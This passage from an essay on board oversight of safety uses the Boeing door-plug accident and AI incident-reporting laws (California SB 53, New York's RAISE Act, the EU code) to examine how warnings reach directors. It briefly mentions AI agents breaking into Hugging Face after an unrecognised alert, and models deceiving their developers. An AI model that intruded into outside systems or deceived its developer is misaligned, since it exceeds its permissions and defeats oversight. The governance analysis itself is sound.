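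The door plug still blew off. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that workers had removed the plug at the factory to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing could find no record of the removal. In 2025 the investigators blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

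Other outside reviewers had already found that the reforms had not reached enough of the company. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and said complicated, frequently changing procedures were confusing staff. Three months later the Justice Department said Boeing had broken a 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing replied that it had honoured the agreement.

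The accident looks like upward loss, because if nobody records that a panel has come off, neither an executive nor a safety committee can learn of it, however often they meet. The directors did know about the wider problems. They had received reports on poor record-keeping, defective parts from a supplier and the repairs those parts required, and in June 2023 the committee heard that the amount of repeated work had risen. In December 2023, a month before the accident, directors were also shown that employees had filed fewer reports through the company's Speak Up channel than in 2022, though such a fall is hard to interpret.

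So the reforms seem to have made it much harder for Boeing's executives to keep a known danger from the board, but did less to address dangers the executives hadn't recognised. Boeing is only one company, and nobody can say how many accidents the new committee prevented. Its experience is still a warning for AI companies, because the clearest failures before the Hugging Face break-in also happened well below board level.

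### Incident reports to governments

AI companies increasingly have to report their worst incidents to governments. The table lists the main rules in force or due to take effect by early 2027.

| Rule | Who must be told | How fast | Does the rule also send the report to the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No |
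| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state | 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for companies that sign it | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No, but a board or similar body should oversee how the company manages serious risks |

California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The companies' promises to their boards are weak on internal use. SB 53's separate channel for staff is the only part of the law that sends safety reports to directors.

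Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California and New York laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Directors could learn a lot from an audit about whether the company follows its own safety rules, especially if they choose the auditor and receive the full findings directly. If management chooses the auditor and receives the findings instead, executives can summarise them for the board, as they can with other documents.

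The European code has the most demanding provisions for boards. It is voluntary, but signing it is a simple way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Signatories should assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the company. A supervisory body, such as the board or one of its committees, should oversee how the company manages these risks and receive assurance that its safeguards are adequate. This is close to what Strine required of Blue Bell, except that a regulator can ask about it before anyone is hurt.

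Short deadlines could make a difference. If OpenAI's responders had recognised the alert of 27 June 2026 as a reportable incident, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 30 June, well before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the break-in began. But a deadline has no effect until someone decides that an incident has occurred, and the responders did not. The alert also probably did not meet California's definition, which covers deaths, injuries and a few other grave events, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

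The American fines are too small to deter much. California and New York both cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. If reporting an incident would delay a release and cost the company $50 million, the fine alone would not make reporting cheaper, even if discovery were certain. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. With a fine that large, reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of discovery passes about 8%. These are maximum fines, and the company pays them. The executive who kept quiet is more likely to fear losing their job.

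Executives may report an incident to a government without telling the board. California keeps the incident reports it receives confidential, so directors can't count on learning about them from the news. Delaware law gives directors a reason to get the reports themselves, because Blue Bell's board also relied on inspectors who reported only to management. A board could require that its safety committee receive every incident report on the same day it goes to a government. An executive would then have to mislead both the regulator and the directors to hide a reportable incident.

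### Whether liability discourages written records

Critics of these duties can argue that they lead people to write less and ask less. Directors are liable for ignoring a warning only if they received it, so a cautious director might prefer not to ask for the worst-case analysis. An executive might call the chair instead of sending a memo. Some of the most damaging evidence against Boeing was a text message in which a company pilot told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Employees at other companies may have decided to be careful what they type. The law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal gave OpenAI its findings orally, which shows that a company can keep even a major investigation largely off paper.

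Delaware punishes directors for having no system to receive warnings, as well as for ignoring them, which weakens this objection. A board without records will struggle to prove that it had such a system. Before suing, Boeing's shareholders used their right to inspect company records and obtained more than 630,000 pages. Zurn inferred that if evidence in the directors' favour wasn't in those pages, it didn't exist, treating missing records much as a suspicious board would treat an executive's silence.

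Weil Gotshal (2021) told directors that the decision showed why they should oversee critical safety risks and document that work in a form they could give to shareholders. Having done so helped Boeing in the 2026 ruling. The shareholders argued that the many reports on manufacturing problems were themselves warnings the board had ignored, but the court refused to treat thorough reporting as "evidence of disloyalty". Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend keeping records of how a company investigates problems and follows them up. They represented Boeing in the case, but they seem right about the incentive to keep such records.

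Companies can also put sensitive advice in writing without showing it to shareholders. In December 2018 Boeing's directors received a four-page legal memo that covered the first crash, and the company blacked out the whole memo before handing over its records. In 2025 Delaware limited shareholders' inspection rights mostly to formal board documents, which should make executives worry less about ordinary emails and directors take more care with their minutes.

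A thick file of board papers protects directors, but the people below them don't get the same protection from what they write. An engineer who writes "this could have been a disaster" may have to explain the sentence to a lawyer years later. An AI company could make engineers less afraid to write such things by giving incident responders a standard form that asks for the worst plausible outcome, so that recording it becomes routine.

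Directors who want protection from liability may also ask for too much information. Nelles and colleagues recount that the court accepted Boeing's argument that warnings lose their meaning if every report counts as one. Directors who read the reports face the same problem. A safety committee of part-time members could receive hundreds of pages before each meeting, enough to satisfy a Delaware judge, and still miss the one incident that mattered. An executive who wanted to hide that incident could include it deep in a long report.
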